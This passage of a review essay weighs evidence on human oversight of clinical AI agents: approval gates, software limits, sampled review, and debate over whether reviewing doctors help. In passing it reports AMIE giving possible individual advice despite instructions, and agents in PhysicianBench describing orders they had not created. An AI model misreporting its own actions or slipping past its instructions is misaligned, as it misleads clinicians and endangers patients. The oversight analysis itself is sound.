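Limits on what an agent can do don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake, and they work best when software enforces them. AMIE was instructed not to give individual advice, and a second agent checked its replies, but raters still saw possible advice, though no definite advice, in 10% of its consultations. However, AMIE could not send the final message to the patient without the doctor's authorization. A hospital can similarly let an agent draft prescriptions without giving it access to the pharmacy. Limits don't prevent errors in the actions they allow. For example, an agent permitted to renew metformin could still renew it for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

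There is little clinical evidence for any of these arrangements. The trials by Qazi, Everett and Jabbour used written cases, and the AMIE oversight study used actors. Brodeur's study had real patients but no comparison group. None of these studies compared review before action with retrospective or sampled review, or measured whether patients recovered. The randomized trial at Penda Health did measure recovery, but its software interrupted clinicians when it detected a possible error in their work, so the trial is weak evidence about doctors who approve an agent's drafts.

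### Whether human vigilance can be the main safeguard

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that hospitals can't rely on clinicians' vigilance to make AI safe, and proposes designing systems that support that vigilance. Later experiments have mostly strengthened this argument.

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, adds that the right clinician is often missing. He told Michigan Law that if a tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check it, a clinic without one gains nothing. He recommends clearly defined roles for reviewers, which would separate explaining a result kindly to a patient from checking that it is correct. He also recommends monitoring how well the human and the AI perform together. For systems that work with little clinician oversight, he proposes that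 experts check random samples, according to The Regulatory Review.

Reviewers may also feel pressure to accept an AI tool's error after noticing it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Agreeing with the tool may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. Some doctors will order the biopsy even though they have noticed the error.

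All this is a strong reason not to make a human reviewer the only serious safeguard, but it does little to justify removing the reviewer. A doctor who catches 60% of dangerous drafts prevents a lot of harm, so a hospital that stops the review needs another safeguard that catches at least as many. Price's random samples would not catch that large a share of rare errors.

### When AI alone does as well as doctors with AI

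A more radical argument is that reviewers make good systems worse. Goh, Weng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model, and found that access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning. The model alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians using ordinary sources. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and found a much smaller gap. Their AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly better than the physicians who worked with it.

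In August 2026, a *JAMA* opinion piece by former White House health policy adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two others generalized from such results, arguing that having humans correct AI errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics). The piece predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

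Reviewers can make a system worse if they catch few errors and overturn many correct answers. They improve it if they are more accurate or intervene only when they have strong evidence.

The experiments are a narrow basis for predicting how autonomous AI would do in a clinic. Everett's figure for AI alone came from 30 answers to six cases, and in both trials somebody had already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* (2026), accepts that on hard reasoning tasks AI alone can outperform doctors who use it, but points out that these tasks are only part of clinical practice. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, sees reason for caution in medicine's long experience with quality improvement. In Penda's trial, for example, AI Consult improved the records without a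 clear benefit to patients.

One reply to the *JAMA* piece is that doctors have information the model lacks. Brodeur's study gives this some support. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the primary care doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had met the patients, while AMIE had only the text conversation. The doctors' advantage may shrink as agents gain access to more of the record. It also disappears if the reviewing doctor sees only what the agent collected, as mostly happens in Utah.

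The second reply concerns accountability. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that AI cannot accept risk or answer for the outcome of a treatment, however accurate it becomes (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026)). That is a good reason to have a person or company that patients can hold responsible, but it doesn't show that someone has to approve every draft. Patients can blame a person who signs an order without reading it, but the signature doesn't make the order safer.

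Patients may also simply want a doctor. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want "to be treated by an LLM". Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, expects AI to master making sense of messy cases, but thinks patients will continue to value much else that physicians offer. He was also one of the three who warned against relying on clinicians' vigilance. The two views are compatible, because patients can value doctors even if doctors are poor at catching an AI's mistakes.

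The evidence on what patients want is limited. Patients in Brodeur's study viewed AI more favorably after using AMIE, but they had volunteered for the study and all had an appointment with a doctor afterwards. Someone who wants a doctor for chest pain may be happy to let software renew an allergy prescription. Clinics could let patients choose between the software and a doctor, provided that those who choose the doctor don't have to wait much longer.

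### Matching oversight to the action

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes four conditions for effective review: the reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene. How easily a clinic can meet these conditions depends on the agent's task. If an action is hard to reverse or could cause serious harm, someone should approve it first. That approval is much less useful if the reviewer is rushed or can see only the agent's own summary.

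The table applies these considerations to five actions. "D" marks a cell based at least partly on data, usually from one system or experiment, and "R" marks one based on reasoning. Every recommendation in the last column is based on reasoning, because none of the trials above compared different kinds of oversight for these actions.

| Action | Can the clinic undo it? | Severity of an error | Time for review | Independent evidence | Suggested oversight |
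|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted message | Only until the patient acts on it (R) | 7% of GPT-4 drafts in 2023 risked severe harm (D) | Usually hours, but minutes for urgent symptoms (R) | The patient's own message and health record (R) | Approval before sending any medical advice; fixed rules that send urgent symptoms straight to a clinician (R) |
| Visit note | Yes, unless another clinician has already relied on it (R) | 5% of drafts in the Davis pilot had an error in the top two grades of harm (D) | Usually the same day (R) | A transcript, which helped AMIE's reviewers correct invented details (D) | Approval before filing; comparison of a sample of signed notes with transcripts (R) |
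| Lab order | Until staff take the sample (R) | Usually low for an extra test, higher for a missing one (R) | Hours, or minutes in an emergency (R) | The list of orders, since agents in PhysicianBench described orders they had not created (D) | Automatic orders under a fixed protocol; a software check that notes and orders match; sampled review (R) |
| Renewal | Until the patient takes the drug (R) | Depends on the drug; Doctronic rated none of its early disagreements with physicians above minor-to-moderate risk (D) | Days, if the patient asks early (R) | In Utah, a fill record but usually not the full health record (D) | Approval before renewing high-risk drugs; sampled review of the others once the clinic has measured the error rate (R) |
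| New prescription | Stopping the drug may not reverse the harm (R) | Usually low for an acne cream, high for a blood thinner (R) | Minutes to days; a countdown made Rosbach and colleagues' experts rely more on AI (D) | An examination, test results and the health record (R) | For high-risk drugs, the doctor decides before seeing the agent's proposal; approval of every prescription (R) |
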